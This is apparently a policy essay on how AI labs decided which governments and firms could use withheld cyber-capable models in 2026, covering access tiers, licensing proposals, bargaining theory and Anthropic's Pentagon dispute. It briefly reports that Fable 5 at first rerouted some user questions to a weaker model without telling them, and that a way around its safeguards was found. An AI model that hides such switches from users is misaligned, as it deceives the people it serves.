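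By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for code that exploits a published software flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers a harmless scanner instead. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but does not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's network, writes the exploit and runs it.

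OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, so a government without it could still use a model of similar skill for most defensive work. By contrast, governments without access to Mythos Preview had no Anthropic model of that class until Fable 5 came out in June. OpenAI's terms did not remove the privacy problem that troubled EU officials. The company warned that it might restrict its most permissive models for customers who wanted it to keep no record of their requests.

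On 11 May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to European companies, governments and cybersecurity authorities, and to EU bodies including the AI Office. *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's dealings with governments, argued that AI developers alone should not decide what is safe. Regnier contrasted a company "proactively offering to give access" with Anthropic, where it was too early even to speculate. Raconteur lists Deutsche Telekom, BBVA and Telefónica among the European firms already using GPT-5.5.

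### Whether rivalry loosened Anthropic's hold

Anthropic had wanted to widen access before OpenAI approached Brussels, as White's promise to British banks shows. It offered ENISA a place in Glasswing less than three weeks after OpenAI's offer to the EU. The timing looks like a response to competition, and OpenAI's offer probably made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to keep withholding access, but there is no evidence on record that the offer changed Anthropic's decision.

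How much a second supplier helped customers depended on what they wanted. A bank looking for flaws in its own software can use any sufficiently skilled model. Japan was already working with GPT-5.5 before it received Mythos, and UK AISI thought for a time that GPT-5.5 might be the strongest model it had tested, though the newer version of Mythos Preview overtook it in May. But an evaluator who wants to know what Mythos can do has to test Mythos. This may be one reason the EU kept negotiating with Anthropic until September, although it already had OpenAI's latest models.

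Anthropic expected the advantage to be brief, predicting in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months.

### Britain's access in September

UK AISI relied on both labs, but in September it could examine OpenAI's best model and not Anthropic's. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

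Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked both companies to hold back their newest models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request affected Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two labs launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). An official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers went first each time and left the British enough time before launch. However, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models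 from UK agency*, treats the request as a change of policy.

Competition between the labs did not help Britain, because both have the same home government. Britain instead lobbied Washington, and the White House had reinstated its access by 12 October, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. That day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the settlement covers Anthropic's withheld models. Narayan was frank about the settlement's durability, saying "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

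### Alliances and the order of access

The table lists the main cases roughly in date order. The last column records U.S. consent or involvement only where officials, companies or press reports have mentioned it, so Washington may have had a say in more cases.

| Recipient | Model | Kind of access | Date (2026) | Who had to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview | Evaluation | April | Anthropic |
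| UK AISI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Evaluation | By 16 April | OpenAI |
| EU bodies, European governments and companies | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defensive and evaluation | Offered 11 May | OpenAI |
| Japan | GPT-5.5 | Defensive | By 2 June | OpenAI |
| Japanese government and some financial institutions | Mythos Preview | Defensive | 2 June | Anthropic and the US Treasury |
| Organisations in India | Mythos Preview | Defensive | 2 June | Anthropic; India also asked Washington |
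| Organisations in South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy and elsewhere; NATO | Mythos Preview | Defensive | 2 June | Anthropic, after working with the US government |
| Large British banks | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Defensive | Promised in April; no date by mid-July | Anthropic and the US administration |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Evaluation | By early September | OpenAI |
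| UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 | Evaluation | Not given, September | Anthropic, which kept it to US organisations |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | Testing | Confirmed 10 September | Anthropic, after US restrictions |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Testing | By 10 September | OpenAI |
| UK AISI | Gemini 4 Argon and others | Evaluation | October | The labs, after the White House relented |

Alliances explain little of this order. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all belong to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, but only Britain had Mythos in April. The other three got access at the same time as neutral Switzerland and India, which belongs to neither Five Eyes nor NATO, as Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* points out. Australia had its own testing institute by May, so UK AISI's advantage was more likely its experience, since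 it had been measuring the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

Friendly relations with Washington seem to have been a condition of joining. The countries known to have joined in June were all American allies or partners, and Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the expansion as one for "like-minded nations". Anthropic's published criterion, the number of people an attack could harm, would not by itself have excluded the makers of widely used Chinese software.

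American organisations took priority over those of allied countries. Even in Britain, the local arms of American lenders got Mythos before the big British banks, and in September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. Britain's closeness to Washington did not prevent the request to withhold new models from UK AISI, but it may have helped to get the request lifted within three weeks. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan credited a long-standing relationship built on trust, along with weeks of talks with the US government and the labs, some of them at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland.

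## The case for and against labs choosing who may use a dangerous model

Anthropic kept control of the list of Mythos users, even when Washington influenced who went on it. Keeping such a list involves deciding to withhold a model from general sale and then choosing which applicants may use it. Anthropic's published reasons are good reasons to restrict Mythos, but much weaker reasons to let Anthropic choose the users.

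### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Labs publish a technical document called a system card with most new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them without human help. This skill is useful both for repairing flaws and for breaking in through them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's security researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave the model's ability to write attacks as a main reason for its limited rollout. They were most concerned that Mythos could turn separate flaws into parts of an attack and then combine them. In one case it chained several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

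The best argument for withholding Mythos is that Anthropic could admit more users later but could not have undone a general release. A lab can cut off access to a hosted model, but it can't recall an attack the model has already written for someone, and it loses control of the model altogether if a thief copies the weights. The argument holds even if Anthropic was unsure how dangerous Mythos was.

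The security profession, by contrast, has long published attack tools openly so that software makers have to fix their products. But in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that makers ought to withhold a tool if it helps malicious users much more than it helps defenders. They expect AI hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, partly because the agents take so little skill to operate. They also note that the cost of a biological laboratory keeps most people from misusing one, while an off-the-shelf model costs very little to run.

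A head start matters because repairs are slow. Each flaw has to be confirmed and reported to the software's maintainers, who must write a fix and get it installed. By June, Anthropic was describing these steps as the bottleneck. The choice of Glasswing partners also makes sense, because when Microsoft or the Linux maintainers repair a flaw, the fix reaches hospitals in countries that never had access to Mythos. But it doesn't protect payment software that a bank wrote itself, so the banks left waiting had a fair complaint.

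Finally, no public body could make the decision. In April no American law required a licence for a model like Mythos, and the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce its rules. Even Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for dangerous models, did not require the company to hold Mythos back, according to a footnote in the system card, so Anthropic used its own discretion. It could have sold the model to everyone, or kept it in-house, which would have left defenders without it. The independent developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen users, wrote on his blog that the risks were credible and that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might in the medium term be the ideal home for such work.

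### A company without a mandate

Anthropic also took a position on foreign policy in its April announcement, citing the new hacking skills as one more reason why the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Governments normally decide which foreign countries get help with their defences, and ministers answer to a parliament for the result. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for those denied access. Anthropic set the tiers for Glasswing. In June it gave a rough criterion, the number of people an attack could harm, but it announced no way for refused applicants to appeal.

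Amodei shares part of this worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June, he recalled that the East India Company and the American trusts of the Gilded Age grew strong enough to capture the state or behave like one, and wrote that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos and does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. But it warns about the precedent, because a less scrupulous company could use the same power to decide who gets AI and what answers they receive.

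Anthropic's defenders can reply that it had no neutral option. Selling Mythos to everyone would have armed hostile governments along with friendly ones, and that too would have been a private decision with consequences for foreign policy. Anthropic also discussed the model with American officials, which gave its choices some public authority, but voters in Finland or Brazil have no more say over the White House than over Anthropic's board. The argument from necessity is also stronger for April, when Anthropic had to act, than for October, when it was still vetting applicants.

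Some cases would be hard for any gatekeeper. Suppose an elected government starts to jail its opponents while its cybersecurity agency has access to Mythos. The agency could use the model to look for flaws in the opposition's phones as easily as in the power grid. If the lab cut off access, the grid would lose a defence. If the lab left access in place, it would be helping the repression. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights say companies should avoid contributing to abuses, but they don't define when a country has stopped being a democracy, and political scientists disagree about how to measure this even in hindsight.

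A powerful state might also demand equal treatment. If China threatened to punish a smaller neighbour whose companies had Mythos, Anthropic would have to weigh the neighbour's safety against its own rules. Neither of its Glasswing announcements covers this case or that of a backsliding ally. A lab can avoid some of this difficulty by admitting organisations instead of countries, since it can close one account without judging a whole state. That works for a software supplier, but not when the user is part of the state, such as a national cybersecurity agency.

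### Who profits from a closed list

Early access to a withheld model could give companies a large advantage over their competitors. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all Glasswing launch partners, sell security products, and JPMorganChase competes with the British banks that had to wait. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of its testing for weak points in under three weeks. Anthropic asked its partners to share what they learned as far as they could, promised a public report within 90 days and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. These measures spread some lessons and repairs, but partners still got months of practice with a tool their competitors could not buy.

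The lab profits as well, since being a trusted partner of the US government can, according to RUSI, protect it from competitors and help it win contracts. The release of Fable 5 showed how a lab's safety measures can also serve its commercial interests. One of Anthropic's filters was aimed at distillation, the training of a rival model on Fable's answers. The Stimson Center reports that, at first, Fable did not tell users when this filter had passed their questions to the weaker model, although it did so for questions about hacking or biology. AI researchers protested, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. Anthropic can defend the filter on security grounds, since a copy of Fable might lack its safeguards, but that doesn't explain why it hid the switch.

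### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

James Lewis, a technology policy fellow at CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the danger was overstated. He writes that hackers and defenders have used automated tools to find flaws for years, and that Mythos is the latest or "perhaps noisiest" of them. He says at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to America's, and notes that China says it has two or three programs with similar effects. He adds that Anthropic is not the first company to use warnings of grave threats for publicity.

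Lewis's point about rival states is a good argument against his main target, the US government's June export controls. Keeping Mythos from China achieves little if China has an equivalent. But Anthropic also argued for withholding Mythos because of criminals and amateurs who lack a state's skills, and Lewis says much less about them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype. It found a large advance in writing attacks, though perhaps a smaller one in finding flaws. Anthropic may also have enjoyed the publicity, but that doesn't make its warning false.

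Anthropic's timetable is more awkward for the company. On 2 June it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have lowered its standard for release. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

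### Other gatekeepers

Most critics of Anthropic's list want someone else to decide who may use a model, or want the lab to decide by published rules, rather than have labs sell every model to everybody. The table compares the main options. The last two exist only as proposals for AI, so their entries describe how such a body would probably work.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Criteria | Appeal |
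|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own list, as in Project Glasswing | The lab, under some influence from its home government | Importance of the software; number of people an attack could harm | None announced |
| Wide access with identity checks, as at OpenAI | The lab, partly by automated checks | Proof of identity and of legitimate defensive work | None announced |
| Anthropic's June framework | A government agency, after outside testing | A short list of violations, including a significant risk of catastrophe | Fast court review, for the lab |
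| Anthropic's October draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The government must persuade a judge first |
| A committee of allied states | Member governments | A shared list of controlled technology or shared political standards | National courts, if any |
| An international body | Its governing board or member states | Published standards for each level of access | Its founders could create one |

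### A licensing process in law

In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, which a regulator must certify before they can carry passengers. A qualified outside tester would examine each of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted the law to include protections against political favouritism.

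Anthropic's accompanying framework (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a lab had skipped the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if testing found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, the framework suggests that the agency might have to sue rather than issue orders itself, and that it should hold all models of equal ability to the same standards. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published its own proposal, in which the evaluator could not stop a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

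David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that models would have to wait for approval while China imposed no such rules. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his view that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and counters that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is limited, because a restaurant inspector doesn't have to evaluate a new technology every few months. But Sacks's complaint about centralisation applies at least as well to one company keeping the list of permitted users.

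The framework would not have settled the disputes over Mythos. It governs whether a lab may release a model and contains very little on who should get access to a model the lab withholds. A lab would have to publish a new system card only for a model on general release. A withheld model would appear in a risk report every six months, and outside users with privileged access would have to keep the model secure. The lab could challenge the agency in court, but a Portuguese bank refused access by the lab would have nowhere to take a complaint.

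### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly circulated a draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the labs, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend one. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

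Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. The bill would create a Commerce official to license the evaluators and write detailed rules, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

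The blogger thezvi collected objections to Anthropic's draft bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He pointed out that unless evaluators were licensed, they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least demanding audit. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, objected that the Commerce Department would have to show that nothing short of a suspension could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Since the draft also appeared to stop state courts from halting a model, he thought it would protect the public less than existing law does. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that in June Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules matched the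 strongest measures in its own framework, and that this draft's rules did not.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's relations with the federal government, replied that the draft was an early text for discussion, that its damage thresholds came from California law, and that Anthropic would revise the language on state powers. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but wanted courts to guard against abuse. thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

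One side fears that the government will misuse emergency powers, and the other fears that it will act too late. Anthropic had lost its best models for nearly three weeks in June because of one letter from the Commerce Department, so it had reason to want a judge to review an unfriendly administration's orders. Bullock conceded that someone who took safety seriously might weaken the emergency powers for fear of how a president would use them. The blogger thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. Anthropic had used the same reasoning to withhold Mythos, and the risk of irreversible harm seems to justify quick action by a government as much as by a company, unless one trusts the company more. A workable compromise would let Commerce stop a model for a few days and then require it to persuade a judge.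 Anthropic's June framework had listed a similar option.

In any case, the draft would have done little for Anthropic's foreign customers. Cimino wrote that it did not replace export controls, the power Commerce had used in June.

### Identity checks, allied committees and an international body

OpenAI kept the decision inside the lab but tried to make it less personal. In April it promised "clear, objective criteria", such as strong identity checks, and said it would automate them over time so that its staff would not arbitrarily pick winners. A small security firm in Estonia could then qualify without knowing anyone at the company. But identity checks only establish who applicants are, and the difficult ones, such as a rival state's intelligence service, could often prove that easily. Somebody still has to decide whether to trust them, and OpenAI kept that decision to itself for its most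 permissive models.

Allied governments could take over the political part of deciding who gets access. Amodei's essay calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and coordinate rules, open to any country that rejects AI-powered repression. He does not explain who would judge whether a member still met that standard. President Macron's earlier "trusted partners" proposal left a similar gap.

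States have tried something similar with hacking tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on which weapons and sensitive technologies need an export licence, added intrusion software to their list. Happe and colleagues describe how researchers and companies complained that the controls hindered ordinary defensive work, such as telling a colleague abroad about a flaw. The United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it. The episode shows that governments can correct a bad definition, but the backlash alone lasted from 2015 to 2017, far too long for models that their makers replace every few months.

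RUSI prefers shared international standards. It wants labs and governments to agree on a vocabulary for levels of access, and to publish what triggers a review and what a "trusted" user must do. Access would last for a set time and cover only what the task needs, which is how security agencies have handled secret files for decades. RUSI argues that a common standard would also help labs resist government pressure, which a company negotiating alone can hardly do. It admits that standards bodies move slowly, so it suggests starting with minimum disclosure rules and leaving formal standards for later.

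Several industry groups and a network of government testing institutes could host such work, although none is yet responsible for deciding on governments' access. A new body could publish criteria and hear complaints from applicants a lab had refused, but it could not make an American lab open a model that the US Commerce Department had ordered closed.

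## The view that AI labs hold power over governments

People who argue about who should choose the users of a withheld model assume that the choice gives a lab some power over the governments that want it. Several writers go further and say that technology companies now compete with states for influence in world politics. The political analyst Ian Bremmer made the best-known version of this claim in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs.

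### The technopolar thesis

According to Bremmer, states have been the main actors in world affairs for nearly four centuries. They fight the wars, write the laws and control what crosses their borders. In a technopolar world, a few very large technology companies share that role. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer's summary of the essay, argues that these companies are sovereign over digital space because they created it and write its rules. His main example is how they responded to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without any government ordering them to, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network the rioters had used.

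Bremmer grants that older companies also shaped politics, but says they worked in physical space and through governments that remained at least nominally in charge. He overstates the contrast. The East India Company had its own army and collected taxes in Bengal, and the British state eventually took its powers away.

Bremmer returned to the thesis in 2025 in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. His strongest example was the war in Ukraine. Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites, but Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Bremmer conceded that governments had regained much control through export bans and industrial policy. He now described a hybrid order in which American companies and the American state were merging, Chinese companies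 served the Communist Party, and Europe was caught in between.

Writers in 2026 have applied the idea to AI labs. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the labs "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right" because they hold most of the knowledge of how to build frontier models and where those models fail. He notes that the US government spent $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models in a dispute over tax or content rules.

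In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) disagrees with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who had urged middle powers to claim a place at the table. She argues that private companies got there first. Her comparison of Nvidia's market value with Germany's slightly larger annual output is weak evidence, because market value reflects all of a company's expected future profits, while output covers one year. Nvidia also cannot tax or conscript anybody. Her better evidence is that states now rely on private companies for capabilities that their own agencies used to have.

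Pope Leo XIV also makes a moral version of the argument in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that private and often transnational companies now drive innovation with more resources than many governments have, and he denies that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a study for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried connects the encyclical with the disputes over Anthropic's models and asks whether a company should have "a de facto veto over state action".

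### How control of access becomes leverage

Starlink gave Musk influence because Ukraine already depended on it. But a lab that withholds a model can influence even governments that have never used it, because the lab decides whether they get access.

The most obvious way for a lab to use that position is to choose who gets its models, which gives everyone left out a reason to court it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic explained its first list of Mythos users by saying it was "not confident that everybody should have access right now". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, called this a deliberate departure from the usual practice of widening access as models improve. Within a month, the finance ministers of the euro countries were asking for the model on behalf of their banks. Mint's *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* describes how the heads of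 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat alongside presidents and prime ministers at the G7 summit in June. The hosts gave up little by including them, so this is weaker evidence of power than the ministers' lobbying. Segal describes the danger that a lab could withdraw a model to punish a government, but there is no public case of this.

A lab that gives a government access to a model can still set terms for as long as the government uses it. It can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse forbidden tasks, and monitor use for breaches. OpenAI says its contracts with the US Defense Department rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that companies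 should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Disagreement over terms also delayed ENISA's access to Mythos.

Labs also choose which version of a model a government gets and when. A government with an older model can announce that it has access, while the lab and its favoured customers use a better one. The lab can then offer the newer model in the next round of talks. In September, ENISA had Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic was probably not using the newer version to bargain with the EU.

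Labs also have an advantage in knowledge. Segal thinks that because labs understand their models better than regulators do, governments could be unprepared for sudden advances or unaware of weaknesses. The June dispute over Fable 5 is an odd example. American officials apparently learned of a way around its safeguards from Amazon, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The government thus heard about both the flaw and its seriousness from companies. But Anthropic had lost control of the information, because Amazon was a customer and could test the model itself. A lab's advantage in knowledge is greatest while it withholds a model and shrinks once outsiders can use it.

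Finally, a lab can act before any law exists, and its private arrangement then becomes the starting point for lawmakers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 came on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic had begun deciding for itself who could use Mythos. The Cairo Review says the order creates a voluntary way for labs to show the government new models before release, without requiring a licence. Fried calls this early access a requirement, and many executives reportedly treat it as one. Moving first also carries a risk for the lab, because a company that calls a model too dangerous for general sale has, the Cairo Review argues, accepted the main premise for state control.

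### Hirschman on the power to interrupt trade

Most of these methods work only because the lab can refuse or end access. The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of trade around that ability in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides gain from trade, so both lose if it stops, but the side that would lose less can threaten to stop it and ask for something in return.

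In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, Eichengreen describes the two mechanisms in Hirschman's book. The first is the "influence effect", in which a dominant state arranges its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman's example was Nazi Germany and the smaller countries of central and eastern Europe. A country that sold much of its harvest to Germany could not quickly find another buyer, while Germany could manage without that country's harvest. Such a threat can work even when unstated, because the weaker partner knows what it would lose. The second is the "supply effect", in which states use trade to stockpile what they need and move their purchases to reliable partners, which makes them harder to threaten.

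Eichengreen infers that coercion tends to become less effective over time. Countries that fear American financial sanctions look for other ways to make payments, and about 1,700 banks now take part, directly or indirectly, in China's alternative to the dollar system. Recent data also suggest that economic size is a poor guide to this sort of power. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

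Hosted access to an AI model is unusually easy to interrupt. A lab can close an account in minutes and lose only one customer's fees, while a government that has built the model into its cyber defences may lose much more. The comparison with Hirschman's Germany has two limits. A German ministry controlled Germany's trade, whereas a lab's own government can also control access to the lab's model. And losing a model does harm only to the extent that the next best one is worse. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) calls that gap the "frontier premium" and expects states without leading labs to be most exposed if it is wide and progress is fast.

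### A bargaining example

Suppose a government wants a withheld model. Let A be what the government gains from access over its next best option, such as a rival's model. Let B be what the lab gains from a deal in fees and reputation, plus any harm it avoids by not refusing. The government may offer a concession worth c, such as lighter regulation or looser rules on what the lab may see. The deal then leaves the government better off by A − c and the lab by B + c. If they split the gains evenly, c = (A − B)/2.

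With A at 40 and B at 10, the government concedes 15 and each side gains 25. The lab has leverage because the government needs the deal more. If a better substitute appears and A falls to 20, the concession drops to 5. If A stays at 40 but the government can credibly threaten a fine that raises B to 40, the concession is 0. A fine that raises B to 60 would make c equal to −10, meaning that the lab would have to concede 10 to the government.

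The lab must believe the government's threat. Raising B from 10 to 40 takes a fine worth 30. If the lab thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the government will impose the fine, the threat raises B by 10, to 20, and the government still concedes 10.

| Situation | A | B | Concession to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Better substitute | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Fine the lab thinks one-third likely | 40 | 20 | 10 |
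| Certain fine | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Third party forbids the deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds a third party, such as the lab's home government, that can forbid the deal. If it does, the government seeking access gains nothing from the lab's consent, and a concession of 15 would leave it 15 worse off. If there were a one-in-three chance that the third party would allow the deal, and the government seeking access had to concede in advance, an even bargain would be a concession of 5 instead of 15.

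The government would do better to take its request to the third party that holds the veto. In the starting case it gains 25 after paying the lab, so it could offer that party up to 25 for permission. This may explain why Japan brought up its banks' access with the US Treasury Secretary.

Real bargains are seldom even, and governments cannot measure A or B precisely. The example also assumes that everything is negotiable. When the American military asked Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its models, Anthropic treated them as non-negotiable.

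### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the hardest test for the view that labs hold power over governments, because it has more money than any lab and can buy from several. It began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the April 2026 order of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Fried writes that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier lab allowed to run its models on classified American networks, and that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on their use. Anthropic held a $200 million contract, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

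In autumn 2025 the department wanted to use Claude on an internal platform called GenAI.mil. It asked Anthropic to replace the limits with wording that allowed "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put similar language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws its dates from the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

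The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", meaning a possible route for spying or sabotage. He made the label formal on 3 March. It usually applies to Chinese companies such as Huawei, and no American company had received it before, according to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). The department cancelled Anthropic's contracts, banned other contractors from using Claude in department work, and gave its own offices 180 days to remove the model.

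*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, sides with the government and argues that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology, change it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. Fried argues more carefully that terms such as "autonomous weapon" are vague, so somebody has to interpret them during a crisis, and the Pentagon did not want that to be a company's executives. By her account, Anthropic held that a developer remains responsible for what customers do with its systems. Both sides were arguing about the power to interrupt that Hirschman described, and the Pentagon took that power seriously enough to use a national security law against it.

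Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label under that law on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 27 August she set it aside altogether. She found that Anthropic had enforced its contract in good faith and that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by trying to make a public example of it for criticising official policy.

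The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic had to challenge this label in the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against their own interference in how the department obtained AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

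On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude once it was in place. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the training, the theoretical possibility of updates, and the model's past refusals, even though Anthropic had since fixed them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

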